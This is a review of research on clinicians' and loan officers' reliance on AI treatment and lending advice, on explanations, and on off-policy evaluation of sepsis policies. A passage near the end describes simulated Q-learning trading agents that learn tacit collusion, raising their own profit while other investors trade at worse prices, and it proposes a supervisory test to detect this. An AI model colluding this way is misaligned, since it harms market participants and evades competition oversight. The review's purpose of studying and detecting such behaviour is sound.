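Nagendran and colleagues showed the AI Clinician's advice to 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor chose hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients shown on a computer, with the first four as practice. The doctor saw only the medical data for some patients. For others, the doctor also saw the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's dose, or that dose with an explanation. The table shows how far the average prescription moved from what doctors chose with the medical data alone.

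| Extra information | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI Clinician's dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI Clinician's dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The advice clearly changed what doctors prescribed, but explaining it did not increase its influence. Doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely.

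The explanation was weak. It listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average of the group of similar patients the AI Clinician had placed them in. A doctor could learn from it why the patient belonged to the group, but not why patients in that group should get the recommended dose. Several doctors also said the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible. Nobody knows the right dose for these patients, so the experiment could measure how much the advice influenced doctors but not whether they were right to be influenced.

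In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four real patients. The researchers picked moments when the AI Clinician's recommendation differed from what most doctors had done. Each clinician treated one patient without advice and one with a recommendation in plain text. For the third, a chart showed which measurements had determined the group the AI Clinician assigned the patient to. For the fourth, a chart compared five treatments by their estimated value and by how often doctors had chosen them.

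Clinicians said the agent raised their confidence about one point more, on a seven-point scale, when they saw the chart of measurements than when they saw text alone. But their confidence in their own treatment choices did not clearly rise, and cases seemed harder with the chart of five treatments than with no advice. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so growing familiarity with the system may account for some of these differences. Clinicians chose the agent's full treatment about 42 per cent of the time with every version, compared with 33 per cent when they had not seen its advice.

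The recordings show why a simple count of agreements is misleading. Seven clinicians never let the agent change a decision, three accepted or rejected its whole recommendation, and two accepted at least part of it every time. The other twelve negotiated, for example by accepting the advice on fluid but not on the vasopressor, or by agreeing to a vasopressor but waiting a couple of hours first to see whether fluid worked.

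One of the twelve clinicians rejected a recommendation because they could not see why the low blood urea result listed in the chart would call for fluid instead of a vasopressor. The chart was only meant to explain how the system had grouped the patient, but the clinician read it as a reason for the treatment, as most people probably would.

### A simulated ward

The most realistic of these experiments took place in a mock intensive care unit in London, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians assessed six patients each. They prescribed doses, saw an AI recommendation and prescribed again. They also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. Four of the six recommendations were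 safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

Physicians stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The paper's abstract instead gives 92 per cent for unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent for safe ones, which is a less fair comparison because only the 92 includes requests for a senior colleague's opinion. Physicians made such requests after 36 per cent of the safe recommendations.

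Physicians evidently can tell very bad advice from ordinary advice, but the experiment doesn't show that explanations helped them do so, because it had no group that saw the advice without explanations. The researchers made up all the recommendations and explanations, and every physician saw the same four kinds of explanation: how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, its predicted effect on mortality, the five most important inputs, and the three most influential past cases.

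*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) provides indirect evidence. The 19 physicians with usable recordings from eye-tracking glasses looked at the AI screen 37 per cent more often when the advice was unsafe, and almost all the extra looks went to the recommendation itself. They also looked at the explanations slightly more often, but that difference could easily be chance, and the sample was too small to rule out a real one. Their ratings of each explanation's usefulness did not match how much they looked at it, making this the second experiment in which doctors' opinions of explanations did not predict how they used them.

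Doctors can also be influenced by advice they reject. Physicians changed their own vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe doses were much further from what physicians had planned, so moving even a small part of the way towards them meant a large change. The physicians who changed their doses the most tended to be those who asked for help.

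### Deliberately wrong advice

Most wrong advice is less obvious than an extreme overdose. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five experts had scored each drug for each patient as a best (1), fair (0.5) or poor (0) choice. The clinicians saw simulated recommendations with different explanations, and a third of the recommendations were wrong.

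| Recommendation | Explanation | Clinicians' average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.357 |
| Right | None | 0.394 |
| Right | Four facts from the patient's history | 0.397 |
| Right | Prescribing rules written by experts | 0.390 |
| Wrong | None | 0.298 |
| Wrong | Four facts from the patient's history | 0.262 |
| Wrong | Prescribing rules written by experts | 0.327 |

The simulated system alone would have scored 0.667. Clinicians scored 0.356 both with and without its help, because the small gains from correct advice cancelled the losses from wrong advice. They scored lowest when a wrong recommendation came with facts from the patient's history. That score was clearly below their unaided score, but the differences between explanations were too small to show that those facts made wrong advice more harmful. The prescribing rules look more promising, perhaps because clinicians can compare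 a rule such as "prefer a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia" with the case, but that difference could also be due to chance.

In a larger randomised experiment, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested how biased diagnostic models affected hospital clinicians in 13 American states who were diagnosing patients with acute respiratory failure. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. A good model made clinicians more accurate, and explanations added to the gain, according to Healthcare Dive. A systematically biased model made them less accurate, and explanations did not significantly help. Jabbour says in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it shows about the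 model.

Expertise also affects how well people judge advice. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10 per cent disagreed with wrong advice about a skin problem. The intensive care physicians in the mock ward did far better, but they were judging crude errors in their own specialty.

### Results from 2026

The best recent evidence for explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The others saw either a diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4, by then an old model. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than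 those who saw only a diagnosis.

When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 per cent with the plain output. These figures do not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75 per cent when it did not. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for this, but disappeared when they kept only the cases in which the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. The list of five diagnoses was worse than no explanation. Radiologists who saw it adopted a wrong first diagnosis at least 63 per cent of the time.

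*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied dosing, which is closer to what a treatment policy does. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 when they saw the system's dose, and 0.89 when they also saw an explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was too small to be statistically reliable. Their confidence rose from 7.2 to 7.8 to 8.5 out of 10. The clinicians saw the same patients each time, at least a week apart, so practice may have helped too.

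The researchers then secretly replaced the explanations for ten patients with nonsense, made by shuffling the credit assigned to each input. The benefit shrank and sometimes became a loss, especially for junior clinicians, so the content of the explanations affected these clinicians' judgment. But He and colleagues had also adjusted their explanation method until its explanations agreed with medical knowledge. If the network had relied on something medically absurd, that adjustment would have tended to hide it, and the clinicians would have lost their best chance of noticing.

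Other results are similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rates only 15.7 per cent of the studies it covers as having a low risk of bias. In one of those studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 per cent accuracy alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and highlighted images. The prediction helped, but the extra 0.8 points with the highlighted images could be due to chance.

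### Loan officers and investors

Finance has fewer experiments, and many use laypeople instead of professionals. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) uses loan approval as its task partly because most laypeople are familiar with it. This makes recruitment easier, but the results may not apply to experienced loan officers.

The clearest evidence that explanations can help people judge when to rely on an algorithm comes from a field experiment with loan officers, which Tian Lu describes in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The officers saw recommendations from an accurate algorithm, and some also saw the factors that had most influenced it. Those officers did not overrule the algorithm much more often, but they were better at choosing when to do so. They tended to step in when the factors seemed to contradict each other or did not fit the applicant.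 As a result, they turned away fewer qualified applicants, with no significant rise in bad loans. Decisions were worse when officers disagreed with the algorithm too often. Lu gives no figures in the interview, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

Lenders may also prefer not to know the reasons. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers on real $10,000 loans. When an explanation showed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They were less reluctant to see the explanations when Chan presented them as purely financial. In a second experiment, people undervalued explanations even when these would have made their decisions more accurate. If a bank makes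 explanations optional, its staff may therefore rarely open them.

Who gives advice can matter more to investors than the reasons for it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied customers of a large German savings bank who were deciding whether to invest in personal loans. Customers followed advice more closely when they knew a banker had made the final decision with an AI's help than when the advice came from the AI alone, particularly for risky investments. The bankers had changed some of the AI's advice without making it better or worse on average. A follow-up experiment suggested that customers followed the bankers because they found a human presence reassuring, not because they thought the advice was better. Customers who followed the advice more closely earned more, but only because the advice was good. *Agentic AI* (2026) cites research by Bertrand,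 Eagan and Maxwell on automated investment advisers, in which explanations sometimes raised customers' trust without improving their understanding.

None of these experiments involved professional traders. The lending results may not apply to trading, because a loan officer eventually finds out whether each borrower repaid, while a trader who overrules an agent may never know whether the resulting profit came from skill or luck.

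### When a better agent disagrees with an expert

Developers hope treatment policies will improve on current practice, so a good policy must sometimes recommend something that experts would not do, but a bad policy does this too. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". In the table at the start of this section, the 27 patients for whom only the agent is right and the 7 for whom only the doctor is right look the same to the doctor, who sees a recommendation that seems wrong in every case.

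A doctor who knew that the agent was right in 27 of those 34 disagreements (79 per cent) should follow its advice unless there was a specific reason not to. For sepsis, nobody knows these numbers. Doctors who trust their own judgement by default are not being irrational, but if the agent's policy is better than theirs, they will miss most of its benefit.

Interviews suggest that many clinicians rely on an agent's advice mainly when it matches their own view. For *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024) interviewed a small group of intensive care doctors and nurses in London about the AI Clinician. The doctors found it most useful when it agreed with them, and otherwise wanted to ask a colleague. A junior doctor would follow its advice on a night shift only if it matched their own view and seemed sensible. Used this way, the agent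 can reassure doctors but will rarely change a treatment.

The experiments have the same limitation. Festor and colleagues defined unsafe doses as extreme ones that most specialists would consider inappropriate, and they acknowledge that an unusual dose might suit some patients. Jacobs and colleagues and He and colleagues used panels of experts to decide which treatments were right. If an agent had found a treatment better than any the experts knew, the researchers would have counted it as a mistake and counted the doctors who rejected it as correct. The experiments can therefore show whether people catch errors that experts would recognise, but not whether people would accept an improvement that experts would fail to recognise.

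### Reasons that a doctor can check

When a person and an agent disagree, an explanation helps only if it looks different when the agent is wrong. A list of important inputs often looks much the same whether the agent is right or wrong. Lu's loan officers benefited because some lists contained a visible contradiction. A doctor could benefit in the same way if the explanation showed that a recommended dose depends on a blood result the doctor already doubts.

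Doctors can also look for evidence that the agent lacks. Eleven of the clinicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study wanted to examine the patient before deciding, for example by using ultrasound or raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid was likely to help. One said they would settle a disagreement with the agent about fluid this way. Such a test would be more useful if the explanation identified which finding would change the recommendation. In a related point about chest X-rays, *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* notes that ratings and final decisions do not show whether people checked the AI's claims against the image.

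Reasons that would persuade a doctor to accept a correct but unfamiliar dose are harder to find. Nagendran and colleagues point out that doctors who judge explanations by whether they make physiological sense will probably reject one based on a pattern they have never seen. Evidence about outcomes is more promising. Some of the clinicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study found the chart of five treatments persuasive because it compared outcomes for similar patients. However, that comparison came from hospital records, so it may be misleading.

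### What else people need

A doctor who can't judge the reasons might still use an accurate statement of how sure the agent is. In Nagendran and colleagues' experiment, the AI Clinician recommended a single dose with no range, even where few similar patients had ever received that dose, which a doctor would want to know. In a visual reasoning task, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found no significant differences between several kinds of added information, but people who saw the AI's stated probabilities were the most accurate and the best at recovering from its errors. Probabilities help only if they are accurate, meaning that advice given with 90 per cent certainty is right nine times in ten. Developers can check this for a diagnosis but not for a sepsis dose, because the right dose stays unknown.

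Systems should also allow for partial acceptance, since half the clinicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study negotiated with the agent. A compromise can be worse than either plan. In an invented case, the agent recommends a little fluid with a vasopressor, which has a Q-value of 80. The doctor prefers a lot of fluid and no vasopressor, which has a Q-value of 74. The doctor compromises by giving a lot of fluid and the vasopressor, a combination with a Q-value of only 66. The AI Clinician estimates values for whole combinations of doses, so a screen could show the doctor the Q-value of a compromise before the nurse gives the drugs.

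A second opinion is the simplest safeguard. In the mock ward, physicians wanted one for 40 per cent of patients before they saw any advice and for 57 per cent after they saw unsafe advice. Junior physicians asked for one far more often than senior ones. They also stopped or passed to a colleague slightly more of the unsafe recommendations, though the difference was not significant. But colleagues can also mislead. Two junior physicians who had decided to stop the AI's unsafe dose changed their minds when the nurse argued for it. Senior and junior doctors have also had much the same training, so they will probably agree that an unusual dose is wrong even when it is better than the usual one.

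## Can tests on past data vouch for an opaque policy?

When a doctor disagrees with an agent about a sepsis dose, evidence about patient outcomes would be more useful than the agent's reasons or the opinion of a colleague with the same training, since these often can't settle the matter. Hospitals already hold records of many thousands of patients, and researchers use them to estimate how patients would have fared under a new policy. This is called off-policy evaluation because the decisions in the data came from doctors rather than the new policy.

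### Giving weights to records

The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the policy would have chosen. A record with T decisions gets the weight

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / d(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / d(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / d(a_T|s_T)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy would choose the treatment the patient received, and d(a|s) is the probability that doctors would. With n patients, whose returns are R₁ to Rₙ,

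estimated value = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ) / n

Suppose the policy always recommends the same dose, and doctors choose that dose half the time. Only one in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ten-step records will match the policy at every step. Each matching record gets a weight of 1,024, and every other record gets zero.

A hospital with 10,240 such records could expect about ten matches. If 12 happened to match and all 12 patients survived, the formula would give a survival rate of 120 per cent. Researchers therefore usually divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This keeps the estimate within the possible range but introduces some bias, and the estimate is still based on only 12 patients.

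Real records can be longer. The usual sepsis set-up has up to 18 four-hour steps, according to *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026). At the same rate of agreement, only one 18-step record in 262,144 would match at every step, but the AI Clinician's developers had only 17,083 admissions to learn from.

Researchers measure how much data an estimate really uses by its effective sample size. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, give the standard formula:

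effective sample size = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

Ten matching records with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one record has a weight of 1,000 and the other nine have weights of 1, the effective sample size falls to about 1.02, because that one patient's record almost entirely determines the result.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* reports an effective sample size of only 1.9 for its language-model policy, from the records of 500 patients. One patient accounted for two thirds of the total weight. For a neural network policy in the same tests, one patient accounted for nearly all of the weight.

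In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) counted the patient records that matched a learned sepsis treatment policy. Of the 3,855 patients in their test data, an average of only 25 matched the policy and so had a weight above zero. The matching patients' stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps instead of 13, because short records match more easily. Even a policy that always chose doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

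Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the need for whole records to match. It trains a separate model to predict the return if the policy made every later decision, by moving each estimate toward

r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

where π(s′) is the policy's choice in the next state. The method can learn from single steps, so it uses far more of the data, but for doses that doctors rarely gave, its predictions are mostly guesswork. It is still better than trusting the policy's own Q-values. In about 450 training runs on stroke data, Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, found that those Q-values gave estimates 5 to 131 times as large as fitted Q-evaluation did.

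### What doctors saw and nobody recorded

Even a million matching records could mislead, because doctors know things that the records leave out. A hidden confounder is an unrecorded factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome.

In an invented example, 1,000 patients have identical records, but half of them look very ill to the doctor at the bedside. Doctors give most of those who look very ill a drug that would lower any patient's risk of death by 5 percentage points.

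| | Given the drug | Not given the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Look very ill | 140 of 400 die (35%) | 40 of 100 die (40%) |
| Look fairly well | 5 of 100 die (5%) | 40 of 400 die (10%) |
| All patients | 145 of 500 die (29%) | 80 of 500 die (16%) |

If everyone got the drug, 20 per cent of patients would die, compared with 25 per cent if nobody did. But the records contain only the bottom row, in which the drug seems to kill people. An agent trained on them would learn to withhold the drug, and that policy would pass a test on the same records.

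Gottesman and colleagues saw a similar distortion in real sepsis data. One importance-sampling method ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above both the learned policy and the doctors. The only records that matched this policy came from patients who received neither treatment, and those patients were less sick to begin with.

Confounding can also enter through the reward. Rhee trained policies on 44,894 Korean stroke patients, with a reward based mainly on how disabled each patient was after three months. Patients who arrive with severe strokes tend to be more disabled later whatever treatment they get, so the reward partly measured how ill they had been at the start. One version of the policy seemed to beat doctors by 0.0101 on this reward. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would appear by chance only 1 time in 5,000. But the gain was tiny, since one point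 on the seven-level disability scale was worth about 0.17. When Rhee subtracted the part of the reward that a patient's initial condition predicted, the gain shrank to 0.0025, which could easily be chance. The correction may also have removed some of the real benefit, but Rhee estimates that it removes only about a quarter of it.

The apparent gain had passed a standard check for hidden confounding, the E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain a result away. But the problem was a recorded factor, stroke severity, which the reward reflected.

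### Vasopressin for septic shock

A study in JAMA shows that even careful work of this kind is hard to interpret. Patients in septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, usually get a vasopressor called norepinephrine first, but doctors disagree about when to add a second, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a reinforcement learning model to decide each hour whether to add it. The study, known as OVISS, used the records of 14,453 patients from 232 American hospitals.

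The researchers trained the model on 3,608 patients in California and tested it mainly on 10,217 patients from other hospitals. Doctors had given vasopressin to 31 per cent of the patients in this second group, but the model recommended it for 87 per cent, typically earlier and at a lower dose of norepinephrine. After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, the researchers found that the odds of dying in hospital were 19 per cent lower when care matched the model's advice. For example, if 40 per cent of patients died when care didn't match the advice, this would correspond to about 35 per cent dying when it did.

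This is an association, because nobody assigned patients at random to matching or non-matching care. Doctors who add vasopressin early may also be watching the patient more closely, as Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, point out that the data omitted important influences on survival, such as which antibiotics patients got and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. The E-value was 1.46, so a hidden influence that changed both the chance of matching care and the risk of death by a factor of 1.46 could explain the whole result, and fast, effective antibiotics might plausibly have that much effect.

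Gottesman and colleagues had already shown why it is risky to judge a policy by how patients fared when doctors happened to agree with it. In their sepsis data, death rates were lowest when the dose given was close to their learned policy's recommendation. They found a similar pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. The sickest patients receive the highest doses and die most often, so almost any policy that usually recommends lower doses will seem to save lives. Unlike that simple comparison, OVISS adjusted for recorded signs of severity, but it couldn't adjust for unrecorded ones.

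Some of the study's own checks were reassuring. For example, care that matched the model's recommendations had no clear link with whether a death fell in an odd or an even time block, which it could not plausibly affect. But the reduction in deaths was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or weighted every part of the reward equally. Direct evidence about the model's timing was also limited. The model recommended vasopressin for 2,362 of the patients whose doctors started it, but only 338 of them got it in the hour the model recommended.

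Murray and colleagues compare OVISS with existing randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. Together, those trials suggest a 5 per cent lower relative risk of death, though the margin of error includes the possibility of no benefit. They did not test the model's timing, so its recommendations might still be right. Its developers say that doctors should not use it at the bedside without randomised trials. The developers also calculated that time since the shock began, organ failure, norepinephrine dose and lactate most influenced its recommendations. These inputs are sensible, but a confounded policy could rely on the same ones.

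Tests on past data also assume that doctors would follow every recommendation. Zhao (2026) argues in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that patients would experience a joint policy, created by doctors accepting, delaying or changing the agent's advice. Half the clinicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study negotiated with the AI Clinician in this way, and no hospital record shows how patients fare under such compromises.

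### Measurements from the future

A mistake in preparing the data can also make the policy worse and hide the damage. *Off by a beat* (Tang et al., 2026) describes one such mistake.

Most sepsis researchers divide patient data into four-hour blocks, as the AI Clinician's developers did. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 55 at 8:00, and a doctor starts a vasopressor at 8:15. The pressure climbs to 75, and its average between 8:00 and noon is 70. If the researchers pair measurements and treatment from the same block, the agent's training data will show a doctor giving a vasopressor in response to a pressure of 70. But the doctor acted on a pressure of 55, and the drug had raised most of the readings that went into the average.

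An agent in a real hospital at 8:00 would not have the average of the next four hours' measurements. It would receive measurements from before 8:00 and apply to them a rule it had learned from measurements taken after treatment began. The correct method pairs the measurements from one block with the treatment in the next, as Sun and Tang do.

Tang and colleagues found the incorrect pairing in about 80 per cent of the papers they reviewed. The error led to the wrong advice in nearly half of patient states. Ordinary tests did not reveal it because researchers had prepared the test records in the same way as the training records, so the policy had access to future information in both.

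This case counts against accepting a good score on past data as a substitute for reasons. But it gives little support to the idea that explanations would have prevented the harm. Researchers found the fault by examining how the data were put together, without explaining any network. A list of important inputs would probably have included blood pressure and lactate, which would have looked reasonable. A readable decision tree trained on the same pairs would have contained the same error. A doctor might have wondered why the tree recommended a vasopressor at a normal blood pressure, but might equally have taken the recommendation for a discovery.

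Even with the corrected pairing, four-hour blocks can put events in the wrong order. If a nurse measures a high blood sugar at 9:00 and raises the insulin dose at 9:10, both events fall in the same block. The corrected method pairs the new dose with blood sugar from the previous block and treats the 9:00 reading as if it came after the dose. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, examined such pairs in intensive care records and found that blocks reversed the apparent order of cause and effect in more than 70 per cent of them.

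Frost and colleagues then measured the consequences in a simulated trial with 30 virtual diabetes patients. A trained agent stood in for a competent doctor and adjusted insulin at irregular times. The researchers used its decisions to train new agents with three algorithms, either on the original data or on versions rearranged into regular intervals. Because the patients were virtual, the researchers could let each new agent treat them and observe the results.

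Every agent trained on data in four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated doctor whose decisions it had learned from, and up to 60 per cent worse than agents trained on the original data. Fitted Q-evaluation was reasonably accurate on the original data, but on data in two-hour or four-hour blocks it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved. Off-policy evaluation can therefore work when the data represent events as they happened, but we can't tell from its score alone whether they do. The size of the effect could be quite different in hospitals, because virtual patients are simpler than real ones and the simulated doctor made decisions at random times, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse.

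Shorter blocks may help, but they also tend to make importance sampling estimates less stable. Sun and Tang compared blocks of one, two, four and eight hours on sepsis records, and policies with one-hour and two-hour blocks did best overall in one of their two set-ups. However, importance sampling multiplies together one ratio per step, and a 72-hour stay has 72 one-hour steps but only 18 four-hour steps.

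### Testing what the policy does

Engineers can also test a policy without estimating how many patients it would save. One easy check is to rebuild the policy and see whether its advice stays the same. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and learned a sepsis policy, then repeated the process four times with a different random start for the sorting. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26 per cent of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14 per cent. Much of the advice therefore depended on arbitrary choices by the developers.

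Another check is to alter a patient's measurements and see how the model changes the dose. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) calls this a counterfactual clinical audit and uses it to compare the responses of two sepsis models with treatment guidelines. One model lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, although rising lactate is a sign of danger. The other responded consistently with the guidelines.

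Ren and Liao warn that agents can copy harmful patterns from records, such as doctors withdrawing treatment from dying patients who are moving to comfort care. An agent trained on records in which high lactate is followed by less treatment may learn to cut treatment for patients whom doctors would try to save. Fitted Q-evaluation and measures of how closely an agent imitates doctors cannot detect this, because the pattern is in the data.

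The audit needs no access to the network's parameters, so a hospital could run it on a supplier's product. But someone has to decide which measurements to change and what the right response would be. If the right response is taken from current guidelines, a policy that had found a better treatment would fail the audit.

Formal verification goes further by calculating the consequences of every recommendation in a mathematical model of the disease. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, used a public sepsis model with 717 states, built from about 17,000 patient records. Once a policy fixes the dose in each state, a program can compute the exact probability of survival in the model, or of any other sequence of events the user defines. A regulator could ask, for example, how often the policy withholds vasopressors from a patient with low blood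 pressure.

In this model, the best possible policy saves 87.51 per cent of patients and the worst saves 63.3 per cent. Gross trained a neural network that matched the best possible result, then shuffled the values of one input at a time to see which inputs changed the network's choices. In 93.4 per cent of states, the most important input was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. The network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. That approach could fail in a hospital where earlier doses were poorly chosen.

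Here, unlike in the timing case, an explanation method raised a serious concern about a policy with a perfect score, but it did not prove the policy was faulty. In the model, each state is a fixed average of similar patients, so the previous dose may simply help the network recognise which state it is in. Checking Gross's suspicion would require a further test, such as changing the previous dose while keeping the patient's condition the same.

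The exact probabilities also apply only to the 717-state model, so a program's proof that a policy saves 87.51 per cent of the model's patients does not show that the policy would save as many real patients. The model's developers used hospital records from 2001 to 2012 to estimate how patients move between states, and any hidden confounding in those records carries over to the model.

### A hundred backtests

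Trading firms run backtests, which test agents on historical prices. Backtests are more informative than hospital records when an agent trades too little to move prices. But computers make them so easy to run that a firm can do thousands, and the best result may be mostly luck.

Suppose a firm builds 100 versions of a portfolio agent, none of which has any skill. By chance, each version's yearly return typically differs from the market's by 15 percentage points. Averaged over a five-year backtest, the typical difference is 15 ÷ √5, or about 6.7 points a year. If the versions are independent, the luckiest of the 100 should beat the market in the backtest by about 2.5 times that much, or 17 points a year, even though its expected advantage in the sixth year is zero.

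The usual protection against this problem, called backtest overfitting, is to keep some data aside and test only the final version on it. But if the firm dislikes the result, changes the agent and tests again, it is using the reserved data to choose the agent. Anyone judging a backtest therefore needs to know how many versions the firm tried, which the winning agent's record does not show.

Medical researchers have the same problem. Rhee tried 14 reward designs and notes that a result should meet a stricter standard after so many attempts. The gain of 0.0101 met that standard but turned out to be mainly due to confounding. A stricter standard makes a lucky result less likely to pass, but it doesn't correct for bad data.

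Agents built on language models introduce another version of the timing error. If the model's training text includes news from 2024, the agent may score well in a backtest on 2024 prices by recalling which companies did well. Firms can avoid this by testing on prices from after the training text ends, but the test is then much shorter.

More history would help separate skill from luck, but markets change. The 36 years of results needed to confirm an advantage of 5 points a year would reach back to 1990, when people on exchange floors still handled much of the trading. An agent that did well then may have learned habits that now lose money. The simulated market of Espana and colleagues has the opposite weakness, since it represents only a short period of trading in one company's shares.

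### Agents that learn to collude

Past prices also can't show how existing agents will respond to a new one. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies this by simulating a market in which several agents have private information about an asset's value and use Q-learning to decide how much to trade.

If every agent trades heavily on good news, the price soon rises to the asset's true value, leaving little profit. Each agent earns more if they all hold back, because the price stays too low for longer. The table uses invented numbers to show one agent's profit against a single rival.

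| | Rival trades lightly | Rival trades heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trades lightly | $100 | $50 |
| Agent trades heavily | $120 | $70 |

Each agent earns more in the short run by trading heavily, whatever its rival does, so two competing agents should end up with $70 each. Instead, the simulated agents learned to trade less heavily and kept their profits above the competitive level, without communicating or being programmed to cooperate.

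Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways this can happen. When there is little random trading, agents can tell from the price that someone has traded heavily. They learn to punish this by trading heavily themselves, so it isn't profitable for long. When there is a lot of random trading, an agent that trades heavily will sometimes lose money through bad luck. It then lowers its Q-value for heavy trading and stops trying it, so it never learns that heavy trading is usually profitable. Agents that learn in the same way all make this mistake, and they all profit from it.

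A firm that judged its agent by profit would see $100 instead of $70 and conclude that training had gone well. Other investors would bear the cost by trading at less accurate prices. Competition authorities usually look for an agreement between firms, but here there would be no messages to find. The researchers could identify the excess profit because they had designed the market and could calculate what competing agents would earn, a figure nobody knows in a real market.

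An explanation of a single trade would not reveal the collusion either. A true explanation might be that the agent bought few shares because the price was only slightly below its estimate of their value. A financial supervisor could learn more by putting the agents in a simulated market, forcing one to trade heavily for a while, and watching whether the others retaliate. Agents that hold back because of a learning mistake would not retaliate, so the supervisor would also have to check whether the forced trades earned more than the agent's Q-values had predicted.

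## What opacity has done to adoption in hospitals and financial firms

Hospitals rarely use learned treatment policies, and researchers often blame opacity. *Black Box to Bedside*, for example, describes opacity as an obstacle to using reinforcement learning for sepsis, and copies neural networks into decision trees to overcome it. If opacity were the main obstacle, hospitals would avoid opaque systems and adopt readable ones.

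But hospitals already use opaque systems. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes several products, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that look for signs of stroke in brain scans and alert specialists. American hospitals also widely adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial system that predicts sepsis with a formula its seller kept secret. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, an independent test later found that it caught only 33 per cent of cases and that only 12 per cent of its alerts were right. However, these systems only flag patients for doctors to look at, and don't recommend what to do as a policy would.

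Making a policy readable has not been enough to get it adopted either. Matsson and colleagues tested their readable treatment trees only on past records, and the AI Clinician has not been adopted, although its policy is a table of 750 doses.

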